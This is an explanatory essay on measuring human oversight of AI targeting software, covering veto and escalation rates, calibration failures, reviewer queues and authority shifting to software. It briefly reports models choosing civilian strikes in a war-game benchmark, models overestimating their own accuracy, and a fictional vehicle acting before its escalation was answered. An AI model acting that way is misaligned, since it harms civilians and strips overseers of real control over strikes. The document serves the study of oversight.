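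*Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* relies on this result for a single group of patients in Nairobi. The method also assumes that the tests make errors independently, which the study justifies by saying that each test detects something different. Three operators who watch the same drone clip, with the software's yellow box around the same truck, will often make the same mistake, and the calculation would count their agreement as accuracy. It would be better to give one analyst the video, another the intercepted signals and a third the ground reports, and to hide the software's label from all three, though few units could spare the staff for this outside an exercise.

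### When a low rate is a warning

A very low veto rate, v, is informative if we have even a rough estimate of p, the share of recommendations that are wrong. Operators can't have refused more wrong recommendations than their total refusals, so wrong approvals make up at least p − v of all recommendations. Suppose independent analysts re-examine a random sample and find that 10% of recommendations are wrong, while operators refuse only 0.5%. Then of the 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, operators approved at least 95, even if every refusal was correct. At a veto rate of 7.8%, the minimum is only 22, so these figures can't distinguish operators who approved 40 wrong recommendations from those who approved 92.

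Even without an estimate of p, an inspector can use veto rates to decide what to examine. Comparisons are most useful when p should be the same on both sides. If a unit distributes recommendations at random among the operators on a shift, they all get roughly the same share of wrong ones, so a lasting difference in their veto rates must come from the operators. Somebody can then review their cases to find out which of them is doing the better job, since the veto rates alone don't show this.

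Tempo can also affect the veto rate. If an operator refuses 8% of recommendations at ten an hour but only 2% at sixty an hour, haste is a likely cause, since the software probably hasn't improved during the busy hours. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts of officers in recent conflicts who approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. But a lower veto rate may be justified when a battle produces many easy and correct recommendations, as an armoured column in the open would. Splitting the figures by type of target helps to separate these explanations. It might also show that operators refuse 15% of vehicles but never a building, perhaps because they can't check what is inside.

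The more finely the data are split, the more chance affects each veto rate. Suppose 20 operators, all as careful as the one in the first example, review 50 recommendations each. On average each refuses about four, but there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one refuses none. A count of zero is a reason to recheck that operator's cases, but it doesn't prove negligence.

Software companies have a similar problem with programmers who review code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) recommends auditing long runs of approvals by the same reviewer and giving reviewers dashboards that show their approval rate over time alongside the defects found later. The study also measured how much effort reviewers put into their comments, to judge whether rising approval reflected earned trust or habit, and the results favoured habit. An army could similarly use the time operators spend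 on the source video, but the defect data would be much harder to collect.

### Why not set a target rate?

If a veto rate near zero is a bad sign, a headquarters might demand a minimum. One argument for doing so comes from signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell wrong from right and their readiness to refuse as separate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains that ability ("sensitivity") rises with the gap between h and f, while readiness depends on how much evidence of a problem the reviewer requires before refusing.

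In the standard version of the theory, the careful operator with h = 60% and f = 2% could become more willing to refuse and reach about h = 85% and f = 10% with no change in ability. The veto rate would rise from 7.8% to 17.5%. The operator would let through 15 wrong targets instead of 40, but would also refuse 90 right ones instead of 18. This change may well be worthwhile where a wrong strike kills civilians and a missed target can wait until tomorrow.

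However, the operator can reach 17.5% without catching any more wrong targets. The operator needs 97 more refusals and can pick the easiest ones: duplicates of targets already struck, low-priority targets that would have lapsed anyway, or vehicles that have obviously driven off. The operator still approves the same 40 wrong targets. A difficult refusal takes time and may annoy the commander, so an operator with a quota has good reason to prefer easy ones. Developers could also help everybody meet the quota by lowering the software's confidence threshold, which would send operators more plainly bad recommendations. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a goal.

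Quotas also force operators to refuse more legitimate targets as the software improves. At p = 2%, a minimum veto rate of 5% requires 50 refusals per 1,000 recommendations, but only 20 of those recommendations are wrong, so even a perfect operator would have to refuse 30 legitimate targets. A rocket launcher spared this way may fire on a town the next morning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes the risks that human intervention introduces, as well as those from the AI, in its definition of effective oversight. In civil government, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways.

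Refusing can also become as automatic as approving. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians who receive too many false alerts can start overriding alerts out of habit and then miss the ones that matter.

Some responses in a log are also reversed later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many physicians who had apparently accepted a drug alert later placed the same order again, so it classed an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. Reviewers of a targeting log could similarly count a refusal as an approval if another operator soon approves the same target.

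A target band is somewhat more sensible than a minimum. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) proposes lower and upper thresholds for a person's propensity to override a robot. The system should alert the person or make it easier to step in when the propensity falls below the band, and a person who is consistently above it may be intervening too much. But these thresholds are based on the drawbacks of switching control between person and robot, and a band for targeting would have to change whenever p changed. The operator who refuses at random would also fall within any band set around the careful operator's rate.

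The veto rate is probably most useful as a reason to examine the case files. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, asks auditors to check rejection and correction rates together with the reasons for rejection and the time spent on review. Ahn also warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and calls for qualitative reviews of individual cases too.

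### What counts as wrong?

In the cases so far, somebody knew which recommendations were wrong. In war, people often never find out. If an operator rejects a strike on the truck under the trees, the truck drives away and nobody searches it. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* notes that when the definitive test is invasive or risky, giving it to apparently healthy people is neither practical nor ethical.

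An army that investigates only the targets it has struck will underestimate how often its software is wrong. The careful operator in the first example approves 922 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, so a perfect investigation of every strike would find an error rate of 4.3%. This is lower than the true rate of 10% because the operator had already rejected 60 of the 100 errors. Investigators who used 4.3% as p would also underestimate how many errors the operator had to catch.

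Even with all the facts, people can disagree about what to count as a mistake. If the truck is carrying drainpipes, the software is plainly wrong. If it is carrying rockets but is parked next to a full apartment block, the identification may be right and the strike still unlawful. A recommendation can also be correct at ten o'clock and wrong at twenty past, when a bus stops alongside. Other recommendations are reasonable on the evidence available but turn out to be mistaken, and it seems unfair to blame the operator for approving them. A unit has to decide how to count all these cases before it can state p, h or f, and a permissive definition of a legitimate target lowers p without making anybody safer.

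Hospitals usually ask a panel of experts to judge whether overrides were appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the experts agreed closely, with scores between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet they judged 12% of kidney-related overrides appropriate in one study and 87.5% in another. Differences between patients and software may explain some of the gap, but the criteria also differed from study to study. High agreement within a panel therefore shows that its members apply the same criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be poor. A military panel would have the same problem if its members all accepted the same loose definition of a combatant.

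### Can a benchmark supply p?

A test of what language models choose to attack might provide a stand-in for p. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1). In each run, a single model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions per turn. The 30 available actions ranged from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a railway station or power plant.

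Drinkall counts civilian strikes per run, whereas p is a share of recommendations. Converting the count to a share would require the total number of strikes, but Drinkall leaves strikes on military targets out of the analysis. A run can contain at most 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so dividing civilian strikes by 252 gives a lower bound on the share. Dividing them by the total of civilian and dual-use strikes gives an upper bound, because including military strikes could only increase the denominator.

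| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one | Dual-use strikes per run | Civilian share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 66.7% | 17.43 | 1.4% to 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 16.83 | 0.6% to 8.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 16.7% | 14.77 | 0.4% to 5.7% |

The worked example's p = 10% falls within the range for LLaMA-3.1, but the ranges are too wide to support it much. The ranges are also based on counting only strikes on purely civilian targets as wrong. The law has no "dual-use" category, so a power plant either is a military objective in the circumstances or isn't. If every dual-use strike were wrong, there would be 6 times as many wrong strikes for LLaMA-3.1 and 17 times as many for Gemini-2.5. Drinkall doesn't claim to measure models against correct answers, and says this kind of decision rarely has a single right answer.

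A more serious limitation is that these errors are too easy to catch. The menu spelled out what each civilian strike would do, for example that hitting the hospital would destroy a medical complex, and all three models still chose civilian targets in some runs. An operator could see the problem just by reading the recommendation. Targeting software is more likely to label a civilian truck a rocket launcher, which is far harder to catch, and the benchmark doesn't test for this.

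Drinkall concedes that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human comparison group and only 30 runs per model. LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other models to strike a civilian target at least once in a run, but its number of civilian strikes differed significantly only from Gemini-2.5's. The models were off-the-shelf versions that their makers have since replaced, and an army might use something quite different.

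The benchmark does suggest that p is not constant. Across all three models, the chance that a turn included a civilian strike rose from 2.5% in the first four turns to 10.9% in the middle five and 25.3% in the last five. If a fielded system behaved like this, an error rate measured in the first week of a campaign would soon be far too low. A consistently attentive operator would veto more recommendations over time, so a steady veto rate would mean that the operator was approving a growing number of wrong targets.

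## What can an escalation rate show?

Few operators could examine every recommendation closely, so in some designs the software escalates doubtful or sensitive cases to a specialist or commander and leaves the rest to operators. The meaning of the escalation rate depends on what triggers an escalation.

Escalation has three main kinds of trigger. The most common is probably low confidence. For example, if the software puts the chance that a truck is a rocket launcher at 62% and the threshold is 90%, the case goes to the commander. A fixed rule might instead escalate anything within 200 metres of a hospital, or any strike with a casualty estimate above five. An agent built on a language model may judge for itself when to escalate.

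Fixed rules are the easiest to inspect and apply regardless of the software's confidence, but they depend on the data behind them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of the February 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. The database still listed the site as a naval facility, so a rule to escalate every school would not have caught this one. Some targeting experts now hope for automatic cross-checks against public maps, which would escalate a case when two sources conflict.

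The escalation rate under fixed rules also depends on where the fighting is. If a unit moves from open desert into a city, its rate may double even if the software and staff stay the same. A unit should therefore report the rate separately for each trigger.

### Coverage and error

Engineers call the confidence trigger selective prediction, in which a model answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the model accepts and risk as the average error on those cases. In many civil uses nobody reviews accepted cases, but in targeting they still go to an operator, so coverage is the share of recommendations that the software does not escalate.

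Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations in a day and 100 are wrong. With invented but plausible figures, the trade-off might look like this:

| Escalate below | Cases escalated | Wrong ones among them | Coverage | Wrong ones not escalated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 80% confidence | 80 | 30 | 92% | 70 | 7.6% |
| 90% confidence | 200 | 50 | 80% | 50 | 6.3% |
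| 95% confidence | 400 | 70 | 60% | 30 | 5.0% |

The trade-off can be a good one. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Their classifier declined to label 40% of the pictures and reached an error rate of 2% on the rest, though an answer counted as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses.

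The main limit of a confidence trigger is that it can't expose errors to which the software assigns high confidence. With the threshold at 90%, 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations carry high confidence and go to operators, who have the least reason to doubt them. The trigger can expose at most the other 50, even if the commander who receives them never makes a mistake. Raising the threshold to 95% sends the commander 20 more wrong recommendations, but also 180 more correct ones.

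An escalation rate of 20% does not show any of this. Software that escalated 200 cases at random would have the same rate but escalate only about 20 wrong recommendations. The share of wrong recommendations that the software escalates, 50% here, would be much more informative. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) uses a similar measure for language-model agents, counting how often wrong final answers acknowledged any remaining uncertainty. To use such a measure, an army would have to find out which recommendations were wrong, as it would to interpret a veto rate.

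A high escalation rate may also mean that the software is bad at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than that it is cautious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

Some escalation rates are constant by design. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains that developers can either fix the coverage, which is the share of cases the classifier decides, and minimise the risk, or fix the acceptable risk and maximise the coverage. If a unit escalates the least certain 20% of cases every day, the rate will be 20% however well the software performs. If the developers fix the risk instead, the rate should rise when the cases get harder, so it is worth monitoring,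 but only if the software's estimate of its own risk is right.

### When confidence is misleading

Software is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental US Air Force target recogniser that was badly calibrated after a change of sensor. The Air Force had given it data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson reported that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its confidence indicated a 90% success rate.

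Military Times dates the test to 2021, but newer software can fail in the same way. A model learns from its training data which patterns tend to go with a correct label. From a new angle, or with a different sensor or camouflage, the same patterns may indicate something else, but the model still computes a score from them. If the Air Force program's confidence was close to 90% on every image, a trigger set to escalate anything below 80% would have escalated nothing, although three-quarters of the labels were wrong. An inspector who saw an escalation rate of zero might have concluded that the software was working well.

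Moving the threshold can fix poor calibration if right answers still score above wrong ones, for example when every score is 20 points too high, but no threshold will separate right answers from wrong ones if both get the same scores. To find out which has happened, testers need cases from the new conditions with known answers, and an army has very few of those in the first days of a campaign.

New conditions can also raise the escalation rate. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that buys an ultrasound machine that reads slightly higher than the old one. The software then reports too many abnormal hearts and calls in groups of expert agents for healthy patients.

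Developers can add a novelty trigger, which escalates any case that looks very different from the training data, even when the system's confidence is high. It might well have caught the images from above. But in a new theatre of war almost every case may look unfamiliar, and the trigger would then escalate almost all of them.

### Software that decides when to ask

When should software ask a person? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule. Let q be the probability that the software is right, c_w the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and c_l the cost of the human labour if it escalates. Acting costs (1 − q) × c_w on average, while escalating always costs c_l. The software should therefore escalate whenever

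q < 1 − c_l ÷ c_w

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the confidence threshold for escalating is 75%. If a wrong strike is 1,000 times as bad as taking up a commander's time, the threshold is 99.9%, and nearly every case should be escalated.

The rule assumes that the person who receives the case always gets it right. If reviewers catch only 60% of wrong recommendations (and never refuse right ones), escalating prevents fewer errors, and the threshold in the four-to-one case falls from 75% to 58%. Fewer cases are therefore worth escalating when reviewers are worse. An army with weak reviewers should probably improve them before it adjusts the threshold.

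DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tested whether eight language models decide sensibly when to escalate if the choice is left to them. The tasks came from records of human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model saw how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, made a prediction, and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which belong to the same family. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was very high. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

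When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Telling one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that an error carried four times the penalty of an escalation barely helped, raising its share of correct choices from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share reached 78.8% when the model also reasoned at length before choosing. After training on worked examples of the penalty calculation, the model chose correctly 100% of the time with the accuracy figure and about 84% of the time without it. In military targeting, nobody can supply a dependable accuracy figure for an individual target, such as a truck under trees.

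None of these tasks was military, and armies may use different models. Still, the results suggest that a contractor who replaces the model in a targeting system could raise or lower the escalation rate by a large factor, even if the targets and orders stay the same.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* treats the balance between pausing too often and too rarely as an unsolved challenge. In the company's usage data, its coding agent pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Frequent questions may be reassuring, but if people come to rely on them, the software decides which cases get human attention, and this transfers authority to it.

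### Four reviewers and 1,920 minutes

Each escalation also takes reviewers' time. Suppose four specialist reviewers work eight-hour shifts, for a total of 1,920 minutes. With the threshold at 90%, they receive 200 cases and can spend 9.6 minutes on each, but at 95% they receive 400 cases and can spend only 4.8 minutes on each.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors when they have 9.6 minutes per recommendation, but only 60% when they have 4.8. They would then catch 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations in the smaller batch and 42 of the 70 in the larger one, so the unit would double its escalation rate and its reviewers would catch three fewer errors. These catch rates are invented, and the larger batch would be better if reviewers caught more than about 64% of its errors. Operators might also have caught some of the 20 extra errors without escalating them, which slightly weakens the case for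 the larger batch.

There is evidence that reviewers are more lenient when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, whose promotions reduce the hours they get for each application. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L is the minutes each case needs, and C is the total minutes available. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the four reviewers can handle at most 192 cases a day.

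Even that is optimistic, because cases arrive at irregular intervals. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalations as a queue with random arrivals. If a review takes 9.6 minutes on average, four reviewers can finish 25 an hour. The framework's formula gives an average wait of about 7 minutes if 20 cases arrive each hour and about 43 minutes if 23.75 do. At 25 an hour, or 200 in a shift, the expected wait grows without limit, so the truck may have left long before anyone opens its file.

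*SARC* requires designers to choose the escalation triggers and the staffing together. If nobody can answer a request while the action is still reversible, the software must treat the request as denied. In targeting, an unanswered request would therefore block the strike.

A mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts that reviewers will also change how they work when risky drafts become more common. The queue lengthens, so each minute spent on a draft delays more of the other work. The reviewer's best policy is then to pass more medium-risk drafts without reading them, even though more of those drafts deserve scrutiny.

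Units can still benefit from escalation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which escalating selected cases detected about 15% more true problems than human oversight of every case, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. Focusing the same amount of attention on fewer cases can work better if the software picks the right ones.

In learning to defer, developers train a rule that chooses which cases to escalate by considering whether the software or the human reviewer is more likely to be right, as well as whether the software is unsure. If analysts do no better than the software on blurred thermal images, there is little point in sending them more. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this research pairs one model with one human and learns the rule from stored expert decisions. To train a rule this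 way, an army would need a large set of its officers' past decisions, along with the correct answers.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds a limit on how many cases each expert receives in each period, and notes that work balanced over a month may not be balanced every day. A monthly average would hide a night on which one officer received 300 cases.

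*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these methods also assume the human never tires. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. The paper's method adjusts for likely fatigue by counting the cases a reviewer has already handled. In one simulated example, a reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up, and then declines towards 70%. The method beat earlier ones at the same coverage, but it was tested only on simulated reviewers.

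Such a system might decide more hard cases itself at four in the morning because the officer on duty is exhausted. This may be sensible for sorting medical images, but for a strike it would usually be better to wait or wake somebody else. The escalation rate would fall overnight even though the targets were no clearer.

### Two military designs

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) is about who sets the triggers. Wei and Shu wrote it after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over restrictions on military use of the company's models. They use "decision sovereignty" to mean that the state keeps control of how AI-supported decisions are made, including which outputs may inform which actions, when a model is updated, and who approves the final action.

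In Wei and Shu's architecture, commercial models produce summaries and options but can't issue commands. A separate state-owned layer checks each output against confidence gates and escalation rules, and automatically sends ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review. People with the proper authority approve any action, and a log records the model version, the rules triggered and what the humans did. Wei and Shu argue that escalation triggers shouldn't exist only in a supplier's prompts or hidden safety layers, because the supplier could change them in an update.

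This is a good argument for state-owned triggers, but it doesn't make them reliable. Even if the state owns the gate, the confidence score comes from the supplier's model. If the army replaces that model, as the architecture is meant to allow, 90% confidence may mean something different, so somebody has to recalibrate the gate after every replacement. Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual. They present no experiments, don't define "ambiguous" and don't suggest an acceptable escalation rate.

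In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would leave more decisions to the machine. They argue that constant human supervision loses the speed of autonomous systems and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam. They would instead extend mission command to these systems. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to do it. Escalation would then be part of the commander's orders.

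Their example is a fictional medical evacuation, not a strike. An uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly covered route and orders the vehicle to report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the total travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

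On the way, the vehicle slows down because it is raising too much dust. This adds 2–3% to the journey, so the vehicle needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle starts the detour anyway. The commander receives the notification partway through the detour and approves.

One advantage of these triggers over a general confidence threshold is that the commander chose them for this mission and can state exactly what they are. A targeting order could similarly require the software to escalate any vehicle within 200 metres of a school, or any target whose latest video is more than 30 minutes old. But the log of the evacuation would show one escalation and one approval, as if the commander had decided on the detour, even though the vehicle had already taken it. Hepworth and colleagues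 regard the detour as an example of disciplined initiative, which seems reasonable when a delay could kill the patient. But if the same software were waiting for permission to strike, going ahead after a lost message would remove the human decision. A useful log therefore needs to record when the software sent each escalation, when somebody answered, and when the action began.

### Reading a falling rate

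Suppose a unit's escalation rate falls from 20% to 8%. The software may have improved and left fewer doubtful cases. Somebody may have made the trigger less sensitive, for example by cutting the confidence threshold from 90% to 80%. Staff may have found the escalations a burden and switched some of them off. Or the software may have been used in unfamiliar conditions and made errors with high confidence.

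A less sensitive trigger sends the commander fewer cases, but a larger share of them are wrong. In the table of 1,000 recommendations, that share rises from 25% to 37.5%, so an attentive commander's veto rate should rise too. The error rate among the cases the software doesn't escalate rises only from 6.3% to 7.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, auditors would have to re-examine roughly 5,500 of those cases, or several days' output, from before the change and as many from after it. Checking the record of settings for a change to the threshold is far easier. Auditing a sample is better suited to detecting a collapse like the one in the Air Force test, which would show up in a few dozen cases.

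Hospitals provide most of the evidence on staff who tire of alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a deteriorating patient, and sometimes deliberately disabled them. In military targeting, disabling an escalation trigger would lower the escalation rate, but if officers leave the trigger on and ignore the cases it sends them, the rate stays at 20%.

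What a unit should do when staff stop responding depends on why they stopped. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used clinic records to test two possible causes, overload from too much complex work and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Adding reviewers would help with overload but would do less for desensitisation. To reduce desensitisation, the software should stop escalating the same parked truck every hour unless something about it has changed.

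It is hard to know how many escalations are too many. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and surveyed them at a single point in time, so it can't establish that the alerts caused these differences. A limit of 20 also might not suit a targeting cell, where one case may take a minute and the next an hour.

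## Who holds the decision, and can a shift be measured?

When a unit limits how many cases its software escalates to an operator, it leaves the rest to the software. Designers can have the software return decisions to the operator when a case becomes uncertain or the stakes rise, and its settings usually record this. Authority can also pass to the software without anyone ordering it, because operators have become used to approving its recommendations, and the approval log then looks the same as it did before the shift.

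### Returning control by design

Engineers have worked on planned transfers of authority since the 1970s, when William Rouse proposed "adaptive aiding", in which a machine gives a person more or less help as circumstances change. The wider field became known as adaptive automation. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, designers introduced it after studies found that performance declined rapidly when people only watched for failures while a machine did the whole task. The new designs therefore gave people small manual tasks from time to time. Much of the early work was for aircraft. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and Deaton, described four main ways to build adaptive automation into an advanced cockpit.

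Each transfer needs a trigger, and *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* lists several: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signs, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted drivers, describes how the machine can hand back some or all of the task to engage a person who seems inattentive, or take over some of it when the person is overloaded.

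In a targeting cell, a trigger based on workload can conflict with one based on uncertainty. On a night with 300 recommendations, the workload trigger would let the software do more because the officers are overloaded. But the front is probably also moving that night and the software's labels are at their least reliable, so the uncertainty trigger would reduce its role. For strikes, the safer response is to slow the flow of recommendations until the officers can keep up.

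Returning control also helps only if the person is ready to use it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as machines took on more of a task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* describes the field's lasting problem as deciding when support should come in or withdraw without making the operator less ready to take back control. A log might show that authority returned to an officer at 02:14, but if that officer had been approving the software's labels since midnight, they may not have been able to judge a target a minute later.

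### A simulated planning cell

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planning cell in which authority moves both ways within an hour. A hypothetical force plans a cyberattack on the air-defence network of a coastal city. The attack would disable the network's servers for 60 minutes so that aircraft could get through, but it might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. A human planner and an AI decision-support agent assess together whether the attack would be proportionate. The model follows six quantities:

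| Quantity | Start | Rises with | Falls with |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, human expertise | 0.50 | Feedback from the AI | Cognitive load |
| A, AI competence | 0.40 | Feedback from the human | Uncertainty in the environment |
| S, shared situation awareness | 0.25 | Updates between the two | Gaps in what each observes |
| T, the human's trust in the AI | 0.40 | AI performance compared with the human's | Opaque or poorly justified advice |
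| U, authority delegated to the AI | 0.20 | Trust and shared awareness | Uncertainty in the environment |
| C, cognitive load | 0.30 | Rate of incoming tasks | Work passed to the AI |

Delegated authority changes at this rate:

Rate of change of U = 0.45 × T + 0.35 × S − 0.25 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0.35, so the starting rate is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, and the AI's authority begins to rise. For the first 30 minutes, the human and the AI learn from each other, trust improves, and the AI cautiously gains authority. Then trust collapses and the AI abruptly loses that authority. A score that weighs military advantage against collateral damage is positive for only 44% of the hour, or about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the force would have to delay, re-plan or abort.

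The planner in Maathuis and Cools's model is a set of equations in Python with invented starting values, and they observed no human subjects. They count in the model's favour that it reproduces expected military behaviour, such as withdrawing autonomy under uncertainty, but they had written that behaviour into the model.

In the equation for authority, rising uncertainty isn't very effective at returning authority to people. If uncertainty rose to 1, presumably its maximum, the starting levels of trust and awareness would still outweigh it (0.2675 against 0.25), and the AI would keep gaining authority. In the simulation, the collapse of trust reversed the trend, while uncertainty was 0.35, the same as at the start. Designers who want uncertainty to return authority to people would need to give it a much larger weight or set a fixed limit on uncertainty above which the software may not act.

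Another problem with the score is that military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so taking authority away from the AI makes the attack look less worthwhile. In reality, the value of disabling an air-defence network is the same whether a person or a program estimates it. The falling score is therefore not evidence about whether a person or a program judges proportionality better.

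A daily average would hide a rise and collapse like the one in the simulation, so a unit with adjustable autonomy should record the setting used for each decision.

### One thousand approvals in January and in June

Decision authority can shift from people to software without anyone planning it or changing a setting. *Losing the Loop*, by Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US military's National Defense University, describes how this happens. As software takes on more, it ranks and filters information and narrows the options before a person sees them. People then question it less as it proves fast and consistent. The paper calls these effects measurable but offers no measurements.

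Counting approvals would not detect such a shift. Suppose a headquarters strikes 1,000 targets in January and another 1,000 in June, and people approve every proposed strike in both months. In January, analysts are the first to propose 300 of the targets and the software is the first to propose 700. In June, analysts are the first to propose 100 and the software 900. The software's share of the search has risen from 70% to 90%, an authority shift of 20 percentage points at that step.

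The shift could have occurred because analysts stopped looking. Or they may be searching as hard as before while the software finds the same trucks an hour earlier, in which case "first proposed" mainly measures speed. To tell these apart, the headquarters could have analysts search a few areas without seeing the software's output, then compare the two lists. If the analysts find most of what the software found, they have lost less authority than the 20 points suggest.

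Raw counts matter too. If the headquarters had struck 3,000 targets in June and analysts had proposed 300 of them, the analysts' share would also have been 10%, even though they proposed as many targets as in January.

A shift towards software is not necessarily bad, since software may find launchers that analysts would have missed. But somebody should have decided that analysts would do less of the searching, and in this example nobody did.

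### Measures for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who revised the ten-level scale of automation in 2000, also argued that a machine can have a different level of automation at each stage of a task. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* lists the four stages as acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A targeting system could be highly automated in the first two and leave the last entirely to people. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI ethics, similarly argues that "in the loop" means little unless somebody states which loop and which stage. It adds that human involvement can change during an operation, so a fixed label for the whole system is of limited use.

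For targeting, the stages that matter most are searching, ranking, framing the options and approving. The figures in this table extend the invented example:

| Stage | Share that the software settles | January | June | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Struck targets that the software proposed first | 70% | 90% | Have analysts search some areas without the software |
| Rank | Targets that people took up in the software's order | 60% | 95% | In an exercise, reorder targets with nearly equal scores |
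| Frame | Strikes in which nobody changed the proposed weapon, timing or casualty estimate | 50% | 85% | Have some officers write their own options first |
| Approve | Strikes that went ahead without a person's approval | 0% | 0% | Withhold approval in a drill and check that the strike stops |

Ranking matters, though it is easy to overlook, because low-ranked targets may lapse before anyone reviews them. Reordering near-equal targets in an exercise would show how much ranking affects which ones operators take up. If they take up whatever is at the top in either order, the software's ranking is determining their choice.

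Framing is harder to measure, because an officer who leaves the casualty estimate unchanged may have checked it and agreed. It is more revealing to count how often officers choose a final plan that the software did not offer. If they did so in 15 of 100 strikes in January and in none by June, they have probably stopped considering plans outside the software's list.

Averaging the four rows would have the same weakness as the weighted score for cyber weapons. A headquarters could lower the average by having officers make trivial changes to the timing of strikes while the software did all the searching.

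### An autonomy ladder from coding agents

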